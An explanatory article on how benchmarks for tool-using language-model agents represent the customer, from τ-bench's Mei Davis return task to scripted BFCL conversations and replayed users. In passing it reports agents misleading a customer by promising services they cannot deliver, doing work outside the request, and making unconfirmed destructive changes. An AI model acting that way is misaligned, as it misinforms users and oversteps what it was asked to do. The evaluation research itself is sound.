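# How to model the user when evaluating tool-using language model agents

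## What a benchmark has to decide about the user

A tool-using agent is a language model that developers have given tools, which are software functions that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce only text. To use a tool, the model writes the function's name and the details it needs, such as an order number. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses the result to choose its next step, which may be another tool call or a message to the user.

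Developers compare agents by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an agreed method of marking. A benchmark for a model that answers exam questions can be a list of questions and an answer key. A benchmark for an agent needs a working copy of a shop or an airline, where the agent's mistakes do no harm. For much of the work that companies want agents to do, it also needs a customer. Benchmark designers disagree about who or what should play the customer, and the meaning of a score depends on their choice.

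### What happens in one episode

An episode is one attempt by one agent at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" for the same thing. The task fixes the starting situation and the conditions for success. The episode takes place in an environment, which is the software that the tools act on. The environment's state is all the data it holds at a given moment, such as orders, addresses and payments. The agent never sees the whole state. It uses some tools to read parts of the state and others to change it.

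*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the interaction between agent and environment in the standard notation of reinforcement learning. At step t the environment is in state s_t and the agent takes an action a_t, either a tool call or a message. The environment moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) and returns an observation, such as the tool's output. The observation shows only part of the state, so the agent has to choose its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far.

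The episode ends when one of the parties declares it finished or when it reaches a turn limit. Grading software then computes the reward, the benchmark's automatic verdict, which is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software can grade the transcript, meaning every message and tool call, or the outcome, meaning the state in which the agent left the environment. The two sometimes disagree. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but only a reservation in the database counts as success. Anthropic also points out that the verdict always applies to the language model together with the harness, the surrounding software that passes messages and runs the tools.

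### Mei Davis and the water bottle

A single task can carry most of what follows. It comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds and deploys such agents. Its retail half, τ-retail, is an imaginary online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. (Sierra has since corrected some of the retail tasks, so current versions may differ in detail from the one in the paper.)

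One of the customers is Mei Davis. Whoever plays her receives a brief, a set of instructions that the agent cannot see. In the brief, Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available, and she is to raise both requests together. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would have saved. She is in debt and feeling low, and she uses few words.

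So Mei knows her name, her zip code, what she wants and how she would choose. Her brief doesn't include an order number, prices or any of the shop's rules, except that she may have to choose. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools. Once it knows who is writing, it can look up her account, the order, each item's identification number and price, and the alternatives in stock, but it can't look up her preference.

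Under the shop's policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. Filing a return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the shop accepts exchanges only on orders marked "delivered", so Mei has to choose. Returning the water bottle brings back 54.04 and exchanging the pet bed and the chair saves 41.64, so by her own rule she should take the return. The correct final database differs from the initial one only by the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to her credit card. The agent must also tell her both amounts.

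Agents do fall into this trap. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents' mistakes on τ-bench, reprints a conversation about Mei's order. The agent finds her account by name and zip code, lists the three items and tells her that she can have both the return and the exchange. The return goes through, but the exchange fails and the agent reports an error.

### Why someone has to stand in for her

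Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting real users for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. To find out whether this week's agent is better than last week's, a developer would need a new group of people similar enough to the last group that any difference in scores comes from the agent.

A benchmark can also do without the customer and give the agent all the required information in one instruction at the start, with no further contact. According to Yao and colleagues, the tool-use benchmarks before theirs did this. In Mei's task, the agent would then still have to read the policy and compare two sums, but it would have nobody to question, inform or get permission from.

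If the benchmark includes a user, the environment has two parts. Yao and colleagues write the state as S = S_db ⊗ S_user, a database component and a user component, and the agent's actions divide in the same way into tool calls and messages. The database component is deterministic. A short Python function computes the result of each tool call, so the same call on the same database always produces the same change and the same output. In their benchmark, a language model composes Mei's replies, which makes the user component stochastic, and the same message to her can draw a different reply on every run. Programmers can write and test the database component like any other software, but no specification exists for how Mei should talk, so the designer has to make one up.

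### Six choices

The designer has to decide what the user knows. Mei's brief describes this in a few sentences of prose. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps, defines it formally. Each task is a tuple (I, S₀, E, K), where I is the instruction given to the agent, S₀ the starting state, E the evaluation function and K the set of things that only the user knows and the agent has to ask for. When K is empty, the agent can work alone. For Mei, K would contain at least her identity and her rule for choosing between the two savings. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, instead divides the description of the user into a profile (personality, habits, preferences), a goal, and knowledge of the subject. What the user knows also depends on what they can see during the episode. In τ-bench, the user sees the agent's messages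 but not its tool calls, so if the agent wrongly tells Mei that the exchange has gone through, she can't check.

A benchmark also has to decide when the user reveals what she knows. Suppose Mei's first message says which of the two she would prefer if she can have only one. The agent then has a strong hint that the shop may not allow both, and it has her decision before asking. If she keeps the preference to herself, the agent has to discover the conflict, explain it and ask her to choose. The second version is a harder test, even though the facts in her brief are the same. AppWorld-UL has a rule for this. The language model playing the user first checks whether the agent's question matches an entry in K. If it does, the user answers in natural language. If it doesn't, the user deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself.

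A benchmark has to decide whether the user reacts to the agent at all. A message written in advance, such as "yes, go ahead", would suit an agent that has just proposed returning the bottle, but it would do damage after a proposal to exchange the chair. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a study of training methods for tool-using agents, describes a case from the same shop in which a customer asks to return an office chair and then decides to exchange it for another. One agent asked for confirmation before filing anything, the customer changed the request, and the exchange went through. Another agent filed the return without asking. By the time the customer mentioned an exchange, the order was no longer eligible, and the agent tried to undo the return with a tool that did not exist. The customer wanted the same thing in both conversations, but the agent's actions determined when the exchange came up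 and whether it was still possible.

Mei can only talk, so every change to her order passes through the agent. This suits a shop but not technical support, where the user is holding the broken phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, therefore lets the simulated user act too. The user has a mock phone with its own state, and tools to read its status bar or switch off airplane mode. The agent cannot use these tools and has to talk the user through using them.

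The designer must also decide how the user behaves when something goes wrong. Mei's brief gives her a mood but has no instructions for what to do if the agent promises an exchange that then fails. She might accept the apology, demand an explanation, ask for a human or leave, and each reaction gives the agent a different chance to recover. It also matters who can end the conversation. In τ-bench the simulated user ends it by sending a stop signal, so a Mei who gives up early cuts off an agent that might have repaired its mistake, and one who is too easily satisfied may stop before she has heard both figures. Designers can also set temperament directly. The voice tests in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the latest version of the family, have adjustable parameters for the caller's patience, readiness to interrupt and tolerance of silence.

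The remaining choice is who judges success. In Mei's case, a program judges by comparing the final database with the correct one and searching the agent's messages for the two amounts. Barres and colleagues list other checks that a designer can combine: whether particular facts about the final state hold (such as the phone being connected), whether plain-language statements about the conversation are true (such as that the agent diagnosed the cause), and whether every action in a reference solution took place. A second language model can apply a written rubric, or people can read the transcripts. The user can also judge, by accepting the work or sending it back.

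These judges will not always agree. In the conversation where the agent promised Mei both things, her order ended up with a return and no exchange, much as the correct database requires. A program that checked only the order might well pass the agent, but a customer would remember the promise. The reverse can also happen. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result than the designers had in mind.

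### The rival designs

*KnowSim* (2026), which concerns simulated users who learn during a conversation, places the options between prewritten users, who cannot react to what the assistant says, and live participants, who do not scale to many combinations of assistant and user. Most current designs lie between these extremes, and one benchmark can combine several. Each design is a particular combination of the six choices.

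- With a single request, the user hands over everything in one opening message and then takes no further part.
- With a written script, the user speaks several times, but the designer has fixed every message and its place in the conversation before the test begins.
- With a role-playing language model, as in τ-bench, the user has a private brief, words each reply in response to the agent, and can talk but not act.
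- With removed information, as in AppWorld-UL, the designer takes a needed fact out of the request and gives it to a simulated user who releases it only when the agent asks.
- With dual control, as in τ²-bench, the user has tools as well as a brief, and the agent can finish some tasks only by guiding the user's hands.
- With prescribed difficulty, the designer writes trying behaviour into the brief, as *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) does with users' emotions in 580 tasks across ten domains, from airlines to basketball.
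- With a user built from records, software extracts the goals, constraints, manner and stopping conditions of a real person from a past session, and a language model plays that person opposite a new agent, as in the 351 sessions that Zhou and colleagues replayed.
- With live people, human participants take the user's part, as 451 of them did on 165 τ-bench tasks for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), and they decide for themselves, within whatever instructions they receive, what to say and when they have had enough.

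## Fixing the user in advance: a single request or a written script

The simplest way to represent Mei Davis is to put everything the agent might need from her brief into one message. A script spreads the same facts over several messages.

### A user who speaks once

When the user is fixed in advance, every agent receives the same words, so a gap between two agents' scores can't arise because one had a more forgetful user. When a run fails, nobody has to work out whether the agent or a language model playing the user made the mistake. Runs also cost less because they don't need calls to that second model. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long advice-seeking conversations, the average conversation took about 9.1 calls to the model under test and 17.2 to the model that played the user.

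The design also fits a common way of using agents, in which people hand over a job and do something else. An agent that interrupts them every few minutes loses much of its value. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) say they don't let agents ask questions because interruptions are often unwelcome in background tasks and automated assistants.

Several of the best-known early benchmarks work this way. ToolBench tests whether a model can find and call the right tools among more than 16,000 real web APIs. SWE-bench gives the agent a software project and the text of a bug report, then runs the project's tests on the edited code. WebArena gives the agent a short task to complete on working copies of websites. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with single requests that often need only one tool call. Its original grader parsed the call into a function name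 and arguments and compared them with a reference answer, without running the call.

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) counted 2,000 test cases in the BFCL of that time, with an average of 0.78 tool calls each. It criticized BFCL and ToolBench for using self-contained, unambiguous requests, which it called "hardly realistic". *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) later reported that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, decisions that depend on earlier results, and long tasks.

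A single request works as a test only if it contains everything the agent needs. When reviewers manually checked SWE-bench to produce SWE-bench Verified, they found bug reports with too little detail to determine what the programmer should do, and tests that rejected valid repairs. An engineer would ask the person who filed the report for details, but an agent in SWE-bench has to guess, and hidden tests decide whether it guessed right. Some designers have responded by deliberately removing facts and adding someone the agent can ask. τ²-Bench has a no-user mode alongside its normal one to measure how much of the difficulty comes from dealing with a user.

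### Requirements that the user never states

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, keep the single request but don't assume that it includes everything the user wants. Their agents operate a simulated iPhone. A user might write "delete old documents to free up space", and the agent is supposed to work out that this excludes active projects and files with no backup. The agent can't ask the user, so the designers put the evidence where it can find it by looking around.

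In one of their tasks, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Pairing and connecting the AirPods would satisfy the request as written, but the phone is playing in stereo, so each listener would get only one channel, and the balance is set far to the right, at 0.85. The agent has to switch on mono audio, center the balance, and resume the podcast, which pauses when the audio switches to mono. The user mentions none of this, but anybody sharing earbuds would expect it. In the run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reprint, an agent inspected the audio settings before changing them and finished the job in eight steps.

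A text file defines each scenario: the request, the apps with their settings and available actions, hidden rules about side effects, and a rubric of usually three to five pass-or-fail criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone from this file without seeing the rubric. It was 98.6% consistent in tests with identical sequences of actions. The agent has up to 50 steps, then GPT-5.2 checks its actions and the final settings against the rubric. The agent passes the scenario only if it meets every criterion.

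Of the 205 scenarios, 70 concern unstated goals, 56 irreversible damage, 46 privacy and 33 accessibility. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models tested, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. On average it met 72.7% of a scenario's criteria, which means it met a little under half in the scenarios it failed. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter read 156 partly successful runs and found agents that acted before checking the relevant settings, turned on the main feature but missed the settings it depended on, or made a permanent change when the user needed a temporary one.

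The 48.3% is hard to interpret as an absolute level. The designers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they used some of the models they later scored to make this selection. They also revised scenarios repeatedly until a model failed. The comparison between models is more informative, although the selection may have affected that too. All of these models predate the current generation.

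A deeper difficulty with the design is that good behavior in some of these tasks might well be to ask. A careful assistant who had to delete someone's old files would show them the list first. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter accept that knowing when to ask is a separate ability and suggest measuring it alongside inference. Their validation reduces the risk that the hidden requirement is only one author's taste, since two other experts had to agree that users would share the expectation. The design seems a reasonable test for an agent that works unattended, but it can't distinguish an agent that would have asked from one that never noticed the problem.

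### Several messages, all written beforehand

A script lets the user make follow-up requests and add new facts while keeping the input identical for every agent. Early versions fixed the agent's side of the conversation too. In API-Bank (261 test cases) and ToolTalk (78), the designers wrote the entire dialogue, and the agent had to supply the tool calls at given points. Lu and colleagues call such a test "off-policy", meaning that the conversation doesn't follow from the agent's choices. If the agent makes a bad call on the second turn, the third turn still begins as though the call had been correct.

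The multi-turn part of BFCL fixes only the user's messages in advance, so the history contains the agent's own messages and calls. It has 800 tasks, built from four versions of each of 200 conversations. The simulated services include a file system, a trading account, travel booking and car controls.

- In the base version, the user's messages and the available tools contain everything the agent needs.
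- In the long-context version, the agent also has everything it needs, but the services return much more data.
- In the missing-function version, the benchmark withholds a necessary tool for one turn and restores it on the next.
- In the missing-parameter version, the user leaves out a necessary value and supplies it in the next message.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the grading code and describe in *CAREFUL-Bench* how it checks each turn. The grader runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and a reference solution's calls on another. The turn passes if the visible state of the two copies matches and the agent has by then obtained every result that the reference calls returned. The task fails if the agent makes no call on a turn where the reference solution makes one. The grader skips turns where the reference solution makes no call.

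Those last two rules determine what an agent gains by asking a question. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines how ten models handle one task with a missing parameter. The user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock. The reference solution makes no call at this turn, because the agent should ask which stock. The next scripted message gives Apple's ticker symbol, AAPL, regardless of what the agent wrote, and the reference solution then places the order.

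Two of the models, gpt-5.4 and gemma-4-31B-it, asked for the ticker, got it in the next message, placed the order and passed. The designer had foreseen their question, so the scripted message read like an answer. After deepseek-v4-flash received the ticker, it pointed out a gap between the requested price and the market price instead of placing the order. A customer might have been glad to know, but the script contains no reply, and the model failed the task.

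Qwen3.6-27B guessed on the first turn that the user meant Apple and bought the shares, which left its account identical to the reference account. When the user later gave the ticker, the model had nothing left to do, so it made no tool call and failed, because the reference solution included one on that turn. A model could still pass after a guess that did no damage. When Liu and Han instructed gpt-5.4 to act without asking, it tried to buy a stock called "PROM", the trading service rejected the order, and the model went on to pass.

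On October 31, 2024, BFCL's maintainers introduced a check for whether models refrained from acting on such turns. They withdrew it eight days later, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. That is a coherent thing to measure, and it often penalizes a bad guess later. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a missing-function task in which xLAM-2-8b, a model specialized in tool calls, ordered 150 Tesla shares with a function that was supposed to be unavailable. When the function became available on the next turn, the model repeated the order, which made the final state incorrect. This pattern accounted for 92.3% of the 78 failures of this kind that the researchers audited for that model. The grader penalizes the double order but does not record whether the model should have asked before placing the first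 one.

### Asking for permission

BFCL handles consent less well than missing information, because no version of its conversations includes a turn in which the user can give consent. Kovalenko and Redchych classified the tools by their effects on the services and examined the base version's reference solutions. In 322 of the 734 turns, the solution deletes something, sends a message, spends money or takes another step they class as destructive, always without first getting confirmation. An agent that stops to check gets no reply, so it fails the turn. In earlier work, they trained a model to ask for confirmation before such steps, and its multi-turn BFCL accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

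They then tried letting the script react slightly to the agent. If the agent proposes a destructive step that the reference solution also takes, the user answers "Yes, please go ahead." If it proposes only destructive steps that the solution doesn't take, the user says no and repeats the original request. If the agent asks a clarifying question, the user repeats the request once. Fixed rules choose among these answers, without a language model.

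Even a scripted user was hard to get right. In a first trial, agents that had finished the request offered to do more, and the scripted user said yes. Qwen3-8B received 21 such answers in 12 conversations and went on to do work outside the original request. Kovalenko and Redchych had to add a rule that the user ignores most questions the agent asks after its first action.

With the repaired rules, the score of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rose from 49.1% to 53.5% (p = 0.003). Most of the gain came from the 101 conversations in which the user had answered something. Of these, 29 passed, up from 11 under the normal script. Models that rarely asked anything scored about the same as before. Two models that asked often didn't improve either, because they didn't reliably act on the answers.

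Most of the useful questions were requests for clarification. Among the 712 conversations that require a destructive step, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed only six with confirmation before every such step, and no other model completed more than one. BFCL's users usually ask outright for the file to be deleted or the message to be sent, and the tool descriptions don't indicate which calls are risky, so these counts are less alarming than they look. Some people would find it tiresome to confirm an instruction they had just given. τ-bench avoids ambiguity about when to confirm because its written policy specifies when the agent must obtain consent.

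Misunderstandings cause the same problem for scripts. If the agent mixes up Mei's return and her exchange, her next scripted line can't correct the mistake and may even read as approval. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *One Battle After Another* that scripts make comparisons controlled and consistent but leave out how a model's earlier replies affect the course of the conversation.

### Replaying a recorded user

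Instead of writing a script, a designer can record one conversation and reuse the user's messages with other models. The messages sound conversational because they come from an actual conversation. In TurnFlow, Chen, Li and colleagues measured how reusing recorded messages affects results.

Their benchmark has 490 scenarios in which requirements accumulate over several turns and the last message tests whether the model has kept track of them. In one, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees discusses a partnership with a nearby coffee shop. She then adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to tell her that the bakery can't manage all this. The grader checks the final reply, not a database, so the results apply to tool-using agents only by analogy.

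TurnFlow's normal user is reactive. A language model first reads the assistant's latest reply and notes, for example, any questions it contains and which of the user's constraints it violates. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake, supplying a fact or going on to the next topic. Finally, a language model puts the move into words. Chen and colleagues compared this user with three fixed alternatives on 200 matched test cases. In "fixed disclosure", templates state the prescribed facts turn by turn. In the replay condition, the model being tested answers a recorded series of user messages. In the last condition, the tested model receives a whole recorded conversation, including the assistant's replies, and writes only the final answer.

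They also tested recordings made with a different model. They took pairs of models that had reached opposite verdicts on the same scenario and gave one model's recording to the other.

| What the model faces | Pass rate | Failures that became passes with another model's recording | Passes that became failures with another model's recording | Verdicts that changed with the model's own recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
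| Recorded conversation, final answer only | 32.5% | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Recorded user messages | 35.0% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Reactive user | 36.5% | – | – | – |
| Fixed disclosure | 43.5% | – | – | – |

Scores are 7.0 points higher with fixed disclosure than with the reactive user, a difference of 14 cases in 200. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the templates, which never omit, paraphrase or move a fact within the conversation, so the accumulated requirements are easier to see. That explanation is plausible, but the gap probably also includes mistakes by the reactive user, which delivered the scenario faithfully in 35 of 40 conversations in a separate manual check. If a simulated user omits a constraint, the model may fail because it never received that information, which is a fault of the test.

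That check also included a half-scripted user, for which each turn's move was set in advance and a language model chose the wording. It was faithful in only 14 of the 40 conversations. In the others, it sometimes omitted a key fact, gave away the answer or contradicted an earlier turn. A user that had the complete scenario and chose what to disclose was faithful in three. A designer who wants a fixed user is apparently better off scripting the exact words than just the moves.

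Recorded user messages can change whether a model passes a case, even though replaying them lowered the average score by only 1.5 points, or three cases. When a model that had failed received the user messages from another model's successful conversation, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When a model that had passed received the user messages from another model's failed conversation, it failed in 54.2%. These figures rose to 62.5% and 60.4% when the other model's replies were included.

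A recorded user's messages respond to an earlier model rather than the one being tested. Suppose the first model warned the bakery owner about staffing and she replied that she might hire a student. A second model that reads her reply learns that staffing is a problem, even if it would never have raised the matter. If the recording also contains the first model's replies, the second model can see the warning and only has to stand by it. A recording of an unsuccessful conversation can also mislead a good model by showing a plan that everyone seems to have accepted. The result then depends partly on which model's conversation the designer recorded.

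The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The control in the last column of the table reuses a model's own conversation, so it doesn't measure how much the verdict would vary between two fresh conversations with the reactive user. Some of the changed verdicts may be due to that variation.

Chen and colleagues also tested single requests. They took 320 cases that models had consistently failed and put all the user's facts, constraints and the final question into one prompt. Half of the failures became passes. Models recovered 81.2% of the cases where the difficulty was keeping track of updates, but only 1.6% of those where they had to reopen an earlier decision. Putting everything in one message sometimes made a case harder. Of 22 cases in that last category that models had passed as conversations, only three still passed as single requests. A score on single requests is therefore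 a poor substitute for a score on conversations, even when the facts are the same.

### Comparisons that need an identical user

For some questions, a user who never reacts works best. Liu and Han show this with the same BFCL conversations whose grading they criticize. Each missing-function or missing-parameter task copies a base task but removes one thing on one turn. The user's earlier messages are the same in both, so the pair forms a controlled experiment in which the agent should act on the complete turn and hold back on the incomplete one. If the user reacted to the agent, the two conversations could diverge before that turn.

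After checking the pairs by hand, they kept 223 in which the action at stake would change something, such as an order or a file. They scored each model by

decision accuracy = ½ × [P(acts | information present) + P(does not act | information removed)].

An agent that always acts or never acts has a decision accuracy of 50%. The best of the seven models, gpt-5.4, reached 80.7%, acting on 83.4% of the complete turns and holding back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. On the same tasks, it ranked sixth by BFCL's official score, with 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest official score, 58.7%, but ranked fifth in decision accuracy, with 77.1%. The top six models are within five points of each other in decision accuracy, so their exact order matters less than the fact that the official score hardly reflects the ability to decide when to act.

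Liu and Han found stronger evidence by changing the prompt. When they told gpt-5.4 to act immediately once it had enough information and not to ask questions, its official score rose by 16.0 points on missing-function tasks and 13.5 on missing-parameter tasks, while its decision accuracy changed by only 1.1 points, well within the margin of error. The opposite instruction, to ask before acting on incomplete information, improved gemma-4-31B-it's decisions by 4.5 points but did not significantly raise its official score. A developer who tuned an agent to the official score would therefore learn to discourage questions. However, in about 55% of the tasks that gpt-5.4 newly passed, it had failed without the instruction because it stopped making calls on a later turn, after it had asked its question and received the information.

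Stored runs with a fixed user are also easy to regrade when someone finds a flaw. Liu and Han computed their decision scores from stored runs, without running the models again. They also listed 31 tasks with faulty reference answers, including bookings with the wrong credit card expiry year. Kovalenko and Redchych regraded stored BFCL runs to count unrequested destructive calls. Under the official score, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets 64.9% and Llama-xLAM-2-8B gets 70.1%. When such calls and duplicate writes count as failures, Sonnet leads, 59.1% to 53.6%. New runs are affordable too. All 800 conversations with Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $2.75.

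An agent's results can still vary between runs when the user is fixed. Kovalenko and Redchych ran open models twice under conditions that turned out to be equivalent, and 22 to 147 of the 800 verdicts changed, depending on the model. A developer therefore needs repeated runs or paired comparisons before treating a score gap of a point or two as real.

The paired measure also records only whether the agent held back, so Liu and Han had to use a language model to check what it said instead. In 86.5% of those replies, the agent asked for the missing information or reported that the tool was unavailable. A script that sends the same next line to every agent can't show whether the agent's question would have obtained the right fact from a customer, or whether the agent would have understood the answer.

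## A language model playing a customer with private instructions

Before language models could hold a conversation, engineers used simulated callers to train and test telephone services that looked up restaurants or train times. The earliest simulated callers followed hand-written rules, such as giving the part of town when the system asked for it. In 2007 Schatzmann and colleagues introduced the agenda-based simulator, which kept what the caller still had to say on a stack, a list from which the program always takes the top item first. For a caller looking for a restaurant, the stack might start with a price range, an area and a request for the phone number, with a goodbye at the bottom. If the system asked about something else, the program put the answer on top, gave it, and returned to the items underneath.

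Such a program doesn't lose track of what it still has to ask for, but someone has to list in advance everything a caller might want or say, and do it again for every new service. A language model needs only a brief in ordinary prose, and can play a customer complaining about a water bottle or a missed flight without further programming, but the designer gives up the explicit list. In the usual arrangement, which *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls stateless, the model draws each message from a distribution π(u_t | G, H_{t−1}, a_t), where G is the brief, H_{t−1} the conversation so far and a_t the agent's latest message. On every turn it has to infer again what it has already asked for and what remains.

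### One conversation in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Every run goes through the same steps.

1. The software loads a fresh copy of the shop's or airline's database. The agent receives the policy document and a description of its tools, and can see the database only through them.
2. A second language model receives the brief and writes the customer's opening message.
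3. The agent calls tools, unseen by the customer, until it has something to write to her.
4. When the agent writes a message, the second model composes a reply from the brief and the conversation so far.
5. When that model judges that the customer's business is finished, it sends a stop signal, and the grading software takes over.

The reward is a product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output.

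The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference solution produces. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every string the task requires, such as a price. Because the factors multiply, there is no partial credit. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle, and the required strings are 54.04 and 41.64.

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
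|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle and states only 54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanges the pet bed and the chair and states both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle without asking her to confirm and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States both amounts and promises both services, then files the return and fails at the exchange | 1 | 1 | 1 |

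The last two agents pass even though they broke the policy or misled the customer. An agent that does everything right but rounds the savings to 54 and 42 dollars would fail. The checks take little compute and produce the same result every time, but they cover only the final state of the database and whether certain strings appear in the agent's messages.

They are also unreliable when the required strings are wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-use evaluations, describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The remaining two cost $402 and $306. The agent made all five expected tool calls correctly, left the database in the right state and told her the total was $708. The agent failed because the task required the string "1628", a total that included the reservations she had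 just asked to cancel.

The form of the reward affects research on why agents fail. In *SABER*, a study from Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) divided agents' actions on τ-bench into those that change data and those that don't, then compared each run with a successful one. Each additional mismatch in the number of data-changing actions was associated with a 55% to 96% fall in the odds of success, depending on the model and domain. For other actions, the fall was 1% to 19%. They conclude that safeguards should focus on the few steps that change data, which seems right for a real shop as well. But some of the contrast follows from how τ-bench scores runs, because an unnecessary refund makes it nearly impossible for the final database to match the expected one, while an unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database.

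### Rewriting the brief until one outcome is left

Comparing databases works only if each task has a single correct final state. Suppose Mei's brief said only that she wanted a return and an exchange. Once she learned she could have only one, the simulated Mei might choose the return on one run and the exchange on the next, and a good agent would fail about half the time. Her rule about the larger saving removes the ambiguity.

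Yao and colleagues developed such rules by trial and error. They drafted a brief, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, and rewrote the brief wherever a reasonable customer could have reached a different outcome. They repeated this until they believed only one outcome was possible under the policy.

This process produces an idealized customer who has made all her decisions before the conversation starts, including which card to use and what to accept if her first choice is sold out. A real customer often doesn't know whether she prefers a refund or an exchange until someone explains the options, and a sensible suggestion may change what she wants. An agent that persuaded Mei to keep the bottle and wait for a sale would fail the task, even if she was grateful. τ-bench therefore tests whether an agent can find out what a customer has already decided and carry it out within the rules, which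 is a large part of customer service but excludes giving advice.

Even the rewriting left many gaps. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task and found briefs without enough detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer may have instructions to pay with "the credit card" but have two on file, only one of which the grader accepts. Some reference answers broke the policy. In a delayed-flight task, the reference answer included sending a $150 certificate, which the airline allows only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. This customer wanted to do neither. In another task, the customer cancels a trip and rebooks it for three people. Cuadron and colleagues judged that a booking with 0, 3, 6 or 9 checked bags would comply, but the original answer allowed only 0.

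They estimate that such faults capped scores at roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. After correcting the answers and extending the briefs, they reran the same agents, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the customer in τ-bench, and averaged each score over three runs.

| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
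| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The original scores were within six points of each other on only 50 tasks, so their order was not very reliable. The difference in gains, 33.6 points for one model and 9.2 for another, is harder to attribute to chance. The faults lowered some scores more than others, so reducing the maximum score by a constant would not have corrected the comparison.

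Other researchers have reached similar counts. *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, lists known faults in the grading or description of 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and the university now uses the other 26 for its main results.

### Succeeding every time: pass^k

A company that deploys an agent needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every day, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

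If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. Nobody knows p, so the developer runs the task n times and counts c successes. Using c/n in place of p would overstate the agent's consistency on average, because raising a number to a power magnifies lucky counts more than it shrinks unlucky ones. Instead, the developer considers every possible group of k runs out of the n and calculates what share of the groups contain only successes:

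pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Any particular group of k runs succeeds throughout with probability p^k, so the expected share is exactly p^k.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials of a task, the estimate for k = 1 is 6/8 = 0.75. For k = 2, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, which gives 0.54. For k = 4, all four runs succeed in 15 of the 70 possible groups, which gives 0.21. For k = 8, the estimate is zero because two of the eight runs failed. The older measure pass@k, which programmers use when they can generate several solutions and keep the one that works, counts a group if at least one run succeeds. For these eight runs, pass@2 is 0.96.

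The curve also shows how failures are distributed across tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So it must have nearly always completed some tasks and rarely completed others.

It is less clear whether this inconsistency comes from the agent or the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues ran the customer at temperature 1 and the agent at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0, a model picks the most likely word, so the same input produces nearly the same output. Most of the variation between two runs therefore starts with the customer. Mei may give her zip code immediately in one run and wait to be asked in the next, and the conversations diverge from there.

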